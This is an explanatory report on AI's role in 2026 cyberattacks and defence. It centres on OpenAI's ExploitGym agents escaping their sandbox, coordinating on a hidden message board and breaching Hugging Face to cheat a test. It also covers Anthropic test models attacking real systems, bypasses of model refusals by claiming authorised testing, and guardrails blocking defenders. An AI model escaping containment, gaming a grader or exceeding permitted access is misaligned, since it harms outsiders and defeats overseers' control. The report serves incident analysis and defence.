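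Some attackers run their agents on stolen access to AI models. Between October 3 and November 5, Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents searching for keys to commercial models. The attackers then used the stolen keys to run the search for more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The agent that probed Perplexity was looking for the same kind of access. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that Amazon had only moderate confidence that the agents it recorded ran on ARTEX, and could not confirm what they claimed to have done elsewhere.

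Several widely repeated counts are larger than the evidence supports.

| Claim | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise's backup service | They tried to sign in to that many customers' systems. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised. |
| A Chinese espionage group breached about 140 organisations in 11 days | It targeted more than 200. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine. |
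| Agents breached more than 100 companies for $5,000 | Reuters identified victims from the agents' records. The cost is a researcher's estimate, and the amount of stolen data is unknown. |

Agents let attackers attempt intrusions with very little effort, so the number of targets will probably grow faster than the number of victims. Still, even by the lowest figures here, agents have helped break into real organisations.

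### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its production systems. The company did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own and that it had been testing them.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known type of software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity that followed, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents escaped the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service OpenAI had provided for installing software.

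The agents then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. Other agents used these to upload datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Within 13 hours of first running code on one server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

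Agents working on separate tasks did this together, using a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems to share credentials and methods. One agent's discovery therefore helped all the others, including agents that OpenAI started later.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it wanted the solution. Another held off running a command on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

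OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already used the test's public source code to work out the code word that counted as the answer. They kept attacking because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

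The agents did less damage than their access might suggest. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. An employee who helped reconstruct the attack said the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

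### How Hugging Face investigated

A language model sorted Hugging Face's security alerts, and links between several of them exposed the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used AI agents to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The time saved is the company's own estimate, since no second team did the same work by hand, but it is plausible for a log of that length.

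This was a success for AI defence, though a late one. The model detected the attack, but its alert could only limit the damage once somebody acted on it. The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on a Saturday, and the company's statement suggests that it responded at the start of the following week. By then the agents had administrator-level access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

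For its investigation, Hugging Face first gave the log to hosted models, which their makers run on their own computers and rent out. These models have guardrails, meaning training and filters that make them refuse certain requests. Forlini reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused a large part of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

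### Do guardrails hinder defenders more than attackers?

Hugging Face pointed out that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, while guardrails had blocked its own staff. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

The incident shows that guardrails can hinder defenders during an emergency, but it is weak evidence of how they affect criminals, because OpenAI had deliberately switched them off for its agents. Other cases provide stronger evidence. In the 1,000 sessions that OALABS recovered, Claude and Codex objected only ten times, and the attacker got past their objections by saying he was carrying out an authorised test. The extortionist of August 2025 had used a similar story. Attackers can also avoid hosted models.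 The FBI found that those using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, because they were capable and cheap and showed no guardrails when the attacker described the work as penetration testing.

But these records come from attackers who carried on. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no victims and usually no log, so nobody knows how many attacks guardrails have prevented. Guardrails could stop most beginners and still seem ineffective in a collection of successful break-ins.

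OpenAI's tests after the incident give some direct evidence that its safeguards work. With the standard instructions and software of its Codex product, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell, in the best case, to 1% or less of its earlier level. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, on records of the attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose safeguards were in question. They also concern agents that drifted into an attack, whereas a criminal would try to get around the reviewer.

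Even when a hosted model does not refuse a request, the company running it can watch for misuse and close the account, as Anthropic did with the campaigns it reported. Nobody can do that once a criminal has downloaded an open-weight model. Google also found a market for stolen access to hosted models, with victims' bills sometimes passing $100,000 in a day. Attackers evidently still want these models, although they may steal access more to avoid paying than to avoid detection.

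The effectiveness of guardrails therefore depends on how much better hosted models are than the ones anyone can download. A refusal leaves the attacker with a weaker tool if the gap is large. If it is small, the attacker loses little by switching, and the guardrails mostly inconvenience defenders who follow the rules. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It did not want the guardrails removed.

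### Trusted access

AI companies have tried to solve the problem by finding out who is asking. Suppose 950 defenders and 50 attackers send a model the same malicious code and ask what it does. A filter that uses only the request must allow all 1,000 or block them all. If the company instead checks identities and approves 80% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers, the model helps 760 defenders and one attacker, but still refuses 190 defenders.

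OpenAI started such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, early in 2026. According to OpenAI, approved defenders meet fewer refusals when they look for flaws or analyse malware. They are still forbidden to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems without permission. In April the company added higher levels of vetting that unlock less restricted models, partly because security companies had complained of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June it began to let approved security companies use its models in their products for customers. This could help small organisations that would never apply for access themselves. Anthropic also restricts its most capable models for security work to a selected group, under Project Glasswing.

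Both programmes existed before July, but Hugging Face still met the refusals. A company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for an application to be approved, so vetting helps only those who applied in advance. Vetting also adds a risk, because an attacker who steals an approved defender's key gets a more helpful model, and the November campaigns showed how actively attackers look for such keys. A vetted defender also still has to send its logs to someone else, which may rule vetting out for organisations whose logs contain customers' secrets.

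A company can reduce these problems by using an approved hosted model for most work and keeping an open-weight one ready for sensitive logs and requests that the hosted model refuses. Using both costs more, and the open-weight model may be easier to mislead with text planted in the log. Google found this weakness in several open-weight models it tested.

### An attacker nobody recognised

Hugging Face suspected that its attacker was using a tool made for security research, but it could not tell which model was involved or who was running it. The company reported the break-in to the police. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

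The two companies discovered by accident what had happened. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to stolen credentials, some of them for Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these the next day, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. The companies then compared their information and found that Hugging Face's records contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

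Hugging Face had failed to identify the attacker but had not accused the wrong party. However, some of its evidence was easy to misread. The agents had launched much of the attack from an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer said the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet (Fortune, 2026). Automatic retaliation against the source would have hit that customer. Even the name of OpenAI's server did not prove who the attacker was, since someone could have hijacked that server too.

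The motive was just as hard to see, because the stolen credentials and captured servers would have looked much the same if a criminal had been in charge. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's investigators later concluded that the whole intrusion had been an attempt to cheat on a test. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

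ARTEX makes this harder, because criminals, spies and researchers can all run the same software. In one case, a security researcher's agent escaped from a test environment and broke into a sales application at WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers. The researcher deleted the customer data the agent took.

### Tests that harm outsiders

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it had reviewed records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems. TechSpot reports that the incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Even at that very low rate, a laboratory that carries out hundreds of thousands of runs should expect some incidents.

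Anthropic had given these models exercises in which they had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret, and had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the real internet. They reached real systems without breaking out of anything, and attacked those systems as if they were part of the exercise.

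In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, the original three and one more. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it went against what the company wants from its models, because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. The false instructions could lead a model to believe it was in a simulation and had no reason to hold back, but Anthropic did not accept this as a full excuse. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The evaluation group METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

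A separate case suggests that better isolation would not solve the whole problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some tests need internet access, so their safety depends partly on how the model behaves online.

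Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees these incidents mainly as failures of containment, and argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The Anthropic cases support this well, because a correct network setting would have prevented them. The OpenAI case supports it only in part. The agents relied on exposed credentials and an open application, but they also found and exploited several zero-days, which timely patching would not have stopped.

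Companies run such tests for good reasons. They need to know what a model can do before deciding which safeguards the public version requires, and they learn little about its abilities if it refuses every task. But the company gets most of the benefit, while the test may harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. That is a reason to hold tests of attacking agents to a stricter standard than ordinary software tests, particularly when an agent has its safeguards turned off.

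### Missed warnings, new controls and a lawsuit

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw some of them using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but said the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents overloaded the software service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on July 7, a day before the agents got out again. The leaders who handled the failure did not know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

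OpenAI has since restricted its test systems' access to the internet and put two independent layers of network controls around its riskiest tests. Monitoring software now reads the models' reasoning and actions during more of their training and testing. If the staff on duty receive a serious alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The company says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it made that judgement in hindsight, having already studied the incident when it improved the monitoring.

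On November 16 California sued OpenAI. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. It wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI had told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were successful attacks.

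One of California's allegations about the new controls is that on September 20 an agent escaped from its test environment during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. If this is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape than in July, when it took more than a week, but still could not reliably stop one.

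OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. Anthropic's incidents support the claim that the problem is not OpenAI's alone, but they do not show whether OpenAI took enough care. No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed its case.

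## Human and organisational weaknesses that AI has not removed

OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert almost two weeks before the company's test agents broke into Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue. Researchers had explained this kind of failure long before security teams had AI.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described one cause in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest, often the hardest tasks, to people. The operator spends most of the day watching a screen, which people do badly when little happens, and slowly loses skill through lack of practice. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over in an unusual situation with weaker skills than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending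 on training.

Front-line security analysts learn what normal activity looks like by sorting thousands of routine alerts. If a model takes over the sorting, they see only the alerts it could not resolve. The team saves time immediately, but in a few years it may have nobody with enough experience to investigate a hard case or notice that the model has gone wrong.

People also tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They miss events the machine did not point out, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to report an event, its users were more likely to miss the event than people without one.

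A low error rate makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model closes 1,000 alerts a day and is wrong about three of them. An analyst who spends two minutes on each alert would need 33 hours to recheck them all. A random sample of 50 has about a 14% chance of including any of the three, and the analyst still has to notice the mistake after a long run of correct answers. A team can measure how well its reviewers notice such mistakes by planting known attacks among the closed alerts, much as airports add images of weapons to their X-ray screens.

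*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to a language model over ten months. Most were about what a command or other technical record meant, or how to word something, and the analysts generally kept the important decisions for themselves. This is safer than asking the model for a verdict, but if it describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, the analyst will still decide on false information. A log of questions gives little evidence of how often analysts acted on wrong answers. Analysts have less choice when a model filters their queue, as with the alert-sorting model that closed many alerts showing real attacks.

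### Who pays for a breach

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that many weaknesses persist because the people who could remove them do not bear the cost of a breach. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was wrong. In Britain the burden of proof fell on the customer, so the banks had less reason to take care and suffered more fraud.

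Companies are similarly tempted to let a model close alerts, because this saves analysts' time while much of the harm from a missed attack falls on customers whose data is stolen. Courts do not always make the company responsible compensate those harmed, and they did not do so for passengers delayed by the CrowdStrike outage.

Suppliers are another example. Outside companies played a part in 48% of the breaches in the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 report, up from 30% a year earlier, according to CISO Platform. Many of these companies had cloud accounts that did not require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and only 23% had fully fixed this, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The supplier pays for the repair, but its customers suffer much of the damage if it does nothing. Anderson's explanation fits these figures, although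 some suppliers may simply lack staff. Suppliers can use AI to list their security gaps in an afternoon, but this does not give them a reason to close those gaps.

### How intruders got in during 2025

Two large annual reports track how intruders get in, using different sets of cases. Mandiant, a Google company, draws on its own investigations of targeted attacks. Verizon combines records from police forces, incident response companies and other contributors around the world. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) puts Verizon's sample at more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries.

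| | Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) | Verizon's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to December 2025 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Exploited software flaws | 32% | 31% |
| Other routes in | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% | Stolen or weak credentials 13% |

Phishing means tricking people into giving away a password or letting an attacker in, and voice phishing does this by telephone. Mandiant's percentages cover only the cases in which investigators could identify how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

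Exploited flaws have nearly the same share in both samples, which makes the figure of about a third more believable. But exploits have led Mandiant's list for six years in a row, while they topped Verizon's for the first time in the report's 19 years. The difference is probably partly because companies seldom hire outside investigators over one stolen mailbox, so Mandiant's sample contains fewer small breaches. Neither sample is random, and neither includes intrusions that nobody noticed.

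In Mandiant's cases, the median time an intruder spent in a network before detection rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to long espionage operations and North Koreans who took IT jobs under false pretences, each with a median of 122 days. The rise therefore does not show that detection got worse everywhere. Organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

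The intrusions in one group of espionage cases lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they no longer have the records of how the break-in happened. A better detector might shorten the next intrusion, but it would not recover the deleted logs.

Mandiant concluded that the vast majority of successful intrusions still stemmed from "fundamental human and systemic failures", and that 2025 was not the year in which AI directly caused breaches. It gives no count to support "vast majority", and the category is broad. An attack on a server left unpatched for a year clearly belongs in it, but an attack through a zero-day fits less well because the owner had no patch to install.

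Verizon's data on patching are stronger evidence. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Across 13,000 organisations, only 26% of these flaws were fully fixed, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, and its researchers consider slow patching a bigger cause of the rise in exploitation than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The 31% figure counts all exploited flaws, with or without AI, although the headline of ThaiCERT's summary attributes it to AI-assisted attacks. The data also end before AI tools for finding flaws became widespread.

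The AI-run campaigns of late 2026 came after both periods. They are a collection of cases, so we cannot calculate rates from them, but many began with the same old mistakes. Zeabur, a company that runs software for its customers, lost more than 3.2 million records to an intruder who used old administrator credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* reports that Zeabur had missed these credentials when it changed others after an incident in August. Zeabur also replaced one key during the attack, but the next scheduled backup copied the new key to a place the intruder could read.

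So far, AI seems to have changed the speed and cost of intrusions more than how attackers get in. In Denmark, someone used a small company's access to the national population register to take data on 8.8 million people. An anonymous hacker said a former employee's leaked password had been enough to get in, though nobody has confirmed this. The main counterexample is the OpenAI agents that found and exploited zero-days.

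### From discovery to installed patch

Before a patch protects anyone, somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix, check that it does not break anything else and publish it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) explains that everyone should keep the details private until the fix is ready, because once they are public, attackers have them and users have no protection. Even a public note describing a code change can reveal the flaw.

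AI has made finding software flaws much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a restricted programme that gave about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software. By May 22, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The table tracks the flaws in those projects that the model rated high or critical.

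| Progress by May 22, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model had rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked them | 1,752 |
| They proved to be real | 1,587 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, though only 62% deserved the high or critical rating. Because so many were real, the model's findings created a great deal of work. People had checked 28% of them, and maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 that Anthropic reported. Those 530 include 175 that Anthropic sent unchecked because the maintainers preferred that. For flaws of all severities, Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for open-source security, quotes Anthropic's totals of 1,596 reported and 97 patched.

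These numbers come from early in the programme. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws already patched, which would leave out the slowest.

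Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and objected to Anthropic asking for the public's trust without releasing details. Anthropic's reason for withholding them is sound, since the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Outsiders could still check part of the count, because 65 of the 75 patches came with a public notice.

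Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable but generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some of these flaws were probably easier to fix, but the companies also had paid staff with the authority to change the code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

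The rise is also visible in the public catalogue of software flaws (CVEs). The catalogue took 18 and a half years to reach its first 100,000 entries but gained another 100,000 in 322 days in 2026, or about 310 a day, according to a researcher quoted in Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability* (2026). In May, some people in the industry speculated that the yearly total could rise tenfold to 480,000, according to Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase*. That implies an earlier total of 48,000 a year. The 2026 pace was more than double that, but far short of ten times. Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, but each organisation has to work out which ones matter to it.

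### The load on maintainers

About 71% of websites use the programming language PHP. The PHP Foundation, which develops it, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Its director told Reuters that in 2026 the project was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, without twice as many people to review them, according to Xataka's *Casi todo internet se sostiene en PHP*.

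According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, from July PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. That is almost seven unusable reports for each published flaw. If each took two hours to rule out, one person would have needed five weeks of full-time work to get through them.

This is a new form of Anderson's problem. Anyone can get a bug report from a model with almost no effort, but an unpaid expert then spends hours checking whether it is true. The sender can do more of that checking before submitting the report. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes an engineer who uses AI to reproduce suspected flaws and, where necessary, supply fixes. Participating maintainers then judged whether each finding was a security flaw, an ordinary bug or a mistake.

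### Two years, twelve days and a leak

In October 2026 the PHP project patched two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. A developer at the PHP Foundation had noticed signs of the underlying memory problem in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, so the developers gave priority to problems that were more clearly dangerous. The possible fixes also risked breaking existing programs or making sites easier to crash, and the developers could not agree on one.

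The security company Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, another security company, later reported another way to exploit the flaw. It said AI had "substantially reduced that barrier" between an old flaw and a usable attack, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

| Step | Time | Part that AI played |
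|---|---|---|
| Acting on the signs noticed in 2024 | About two years | None until researchers used it to find an attack |
| Finding a working attack | 12 days for Calif | Searched under the direction of researchers |
| Agreeing on a fix and releasing it | 71 days | Helped check reports and reproduce attacks, while people chose the fix |
| Installing the fix | Incomplete after three days at 48% of sites | Unclear |

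The longest delay occurred because people could not reach a decision. The foundation called this a "structural failure" and is changing its rules so that a majority can decide and leaders step in earlier. Leaving the problem alone was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now, because finding an attack then would have taken rare skill and a lot of time.

The project planned to publish the fix on October 22. Around October 20, the flaws' CVE numbers spread on social media with a wrong severity score, so the project moved the release up by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and Chainguard, a security company with early access to the fix, released repaired software before the official announcement. Attackers could study the fix before most owners could install it. None of these mistakes required AI, though AI tools that compare old and new versions of software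 make such a leak more useful to attackers.

Sites were also slow to install the fix. Three days after its release, 48% of PHP sites still lacked it, according to the columnist 吉政 in *PHPの脆弱性対応の舞台裏、今後選ばれる技術の条件とは*, citing the newspaper Nikkei. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. The project took the unusual step of publishing source code fixes for three of these versions, but someone still had to build and install them. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for those companies to act.

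Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not patch them immediately. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services did so, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's cyber security agency took down the website that carried its advice about the flaws.

By October 26, one laboratory's decoy servers and monitors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity had seen 35 attacks succeed against decoys he had made easy to exploit. But that day SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that there had been no mass exploitation and no publicly confirmed break-in at a real organisation.

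In a targeted campaign on October 23 and 24, attackers whom researchers linked to China had already used PHP2Shell and a second flaw to take over about 25 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and management servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. The company confirmed this on October 29. About three weeks after the fix, the public record still showed millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

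Some experts concluded that the alarm had been overblown. A working attack needed details of each server's memory layout, which differs between installations, so one attack could not take over the whole web. Hurried patching and shutdowns may also have helped, though nobody can tell by how much. Unpatched servers are still in danger, because the security company Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished attack that works on ordinary configurations. In November, researchers using AI found another PHP flaw that could let attackers in, and server owners had to patch again.

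### When searching costs almost nothing

A forgotten server used to be fairly safe because few attackers would come across it. The owner's expected loss is roughly the chance that an attacker finds the server, times the chance that the attack works, times the damage it would do. AI can raise the chance that an attacker finds the server, even if the server and its flaw stay the same.

Suppose a company has patched 99.5% of its 10,000 machines, leaving 50 vulnerable. An attacker with time to examine 100 machines at random has about a 39% chance of finding a vulnerable one. If the company patches 99.9%, ten remain vulnerable and the chance falls to about 10%. An agent that can examine every machine will find a vulnerable one in either case. Against that agent, the extra patching helps mainly by leaving fewer machines to take over, and the company needs other barriers behind those machines.

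The attack on the Palo Alto firewalls shows how such a search can work. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that the attackers identified 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed the list to 240 that were vulnerable and broke into 24. Although they had studied nine versions of the firewall's software beforehand, only about 10% of their attempts succeeded. Researchers found several AI tools among the attackers' files but could not fully separate the tools' work from the attackers' own.

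The break-ins depended on an old mistake by the owners, who had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet. Palo Alto Networks said the affected devices made up about 0.02% of its installed base. That small share would protect their owners only if attackers picked targets at random.

Automated sorting could also make stolen passwords more dangerous. Criminals usually collect them in bulk, and someone has to pick out the valuable ones before using or selling them, so a login may sit unused for weeks. Among the ransomware victims in Verizon's report whose credentials had leaked earlier, half suffered the attack within 95 days of the leak. An agent that sorts and tries the passwords within hours would leave much less time to change them. In one contest, the attacking agent searched thoroughly enough to find factory credentials that the defender had left in place.

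Defenders can run the same search with better information, because they have a list of their machines and the right to log in to them. They can check staff passwords against known leaks, or look for management pages that are open to the internet. But the results help only if someone acts on them, and in Verizon's data, outside companies took close to eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions that checks had found.

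### Weaknesses that defenders have reduced

The clearest measured success is a login method that does not depend on people spotting a fake website. A security key or passkey keeps a secret on the user's device and uses it to answer a challenge from the website. The answer works only for the genuine web address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. In 2019 Google and university researchers reported that no account protected only by security keys fell to targeted phishing during their study. Text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones.

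That study is older than today's AI agents, but a more convincing message should not help attackers defeat this method, because the device checks the address whatever the user believes. Attackers can still get around it by stealing the browser cookie that keeps a user logged in, and changing the password may not cancel that cookie. They can also phone a help desk and ask it to register a new device.

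With automatic patching, fixes no longer wait for each owner to act, and the fast repairs at Mozilla show that AI can help a well-staffed company produce them. But the Mozilla results are a count of repaired flaws, and nobody knows how many break-ins the repairs prevented. Automatic patching does not help a site running a version of PHP that no longer gets regular updates. It can also break a working service, so owners need staged releases and a quick way to undo an update.

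Filters can give owners time to patch. When the PHP2Shell flaws became public, Cloudflare already had rules in place against the known attacks and applied them for all its customers, including those on free plans. Japan's computer emergency centre warned that such measures block only particular routes of attack and do not replace the patch. Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but that number does not show how many would have succeeded without its rules.

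The evidence for AI-assisted detection is mixed. AI helped detect the attacks on Perplexity and Hugging Face, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. These are individual cases, mostly from companies with an interest in the result. A larger share of organisations now discover intrusions themselves, which is encouraging, but Mandiant does not attribute the rise to AI, and better logs or more staff could also explain it.

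Email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions in Mandiant's sample in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Better mail filters may be one reason for the fall, since Mandiant notes that automated controls have more difficulty stopping a live conversation. Attackers who moved from email to the telephone still relied on an employee's willingness to help. A help desk can make such attacks harder by calling the employee back on the number in company records before resetting a login.
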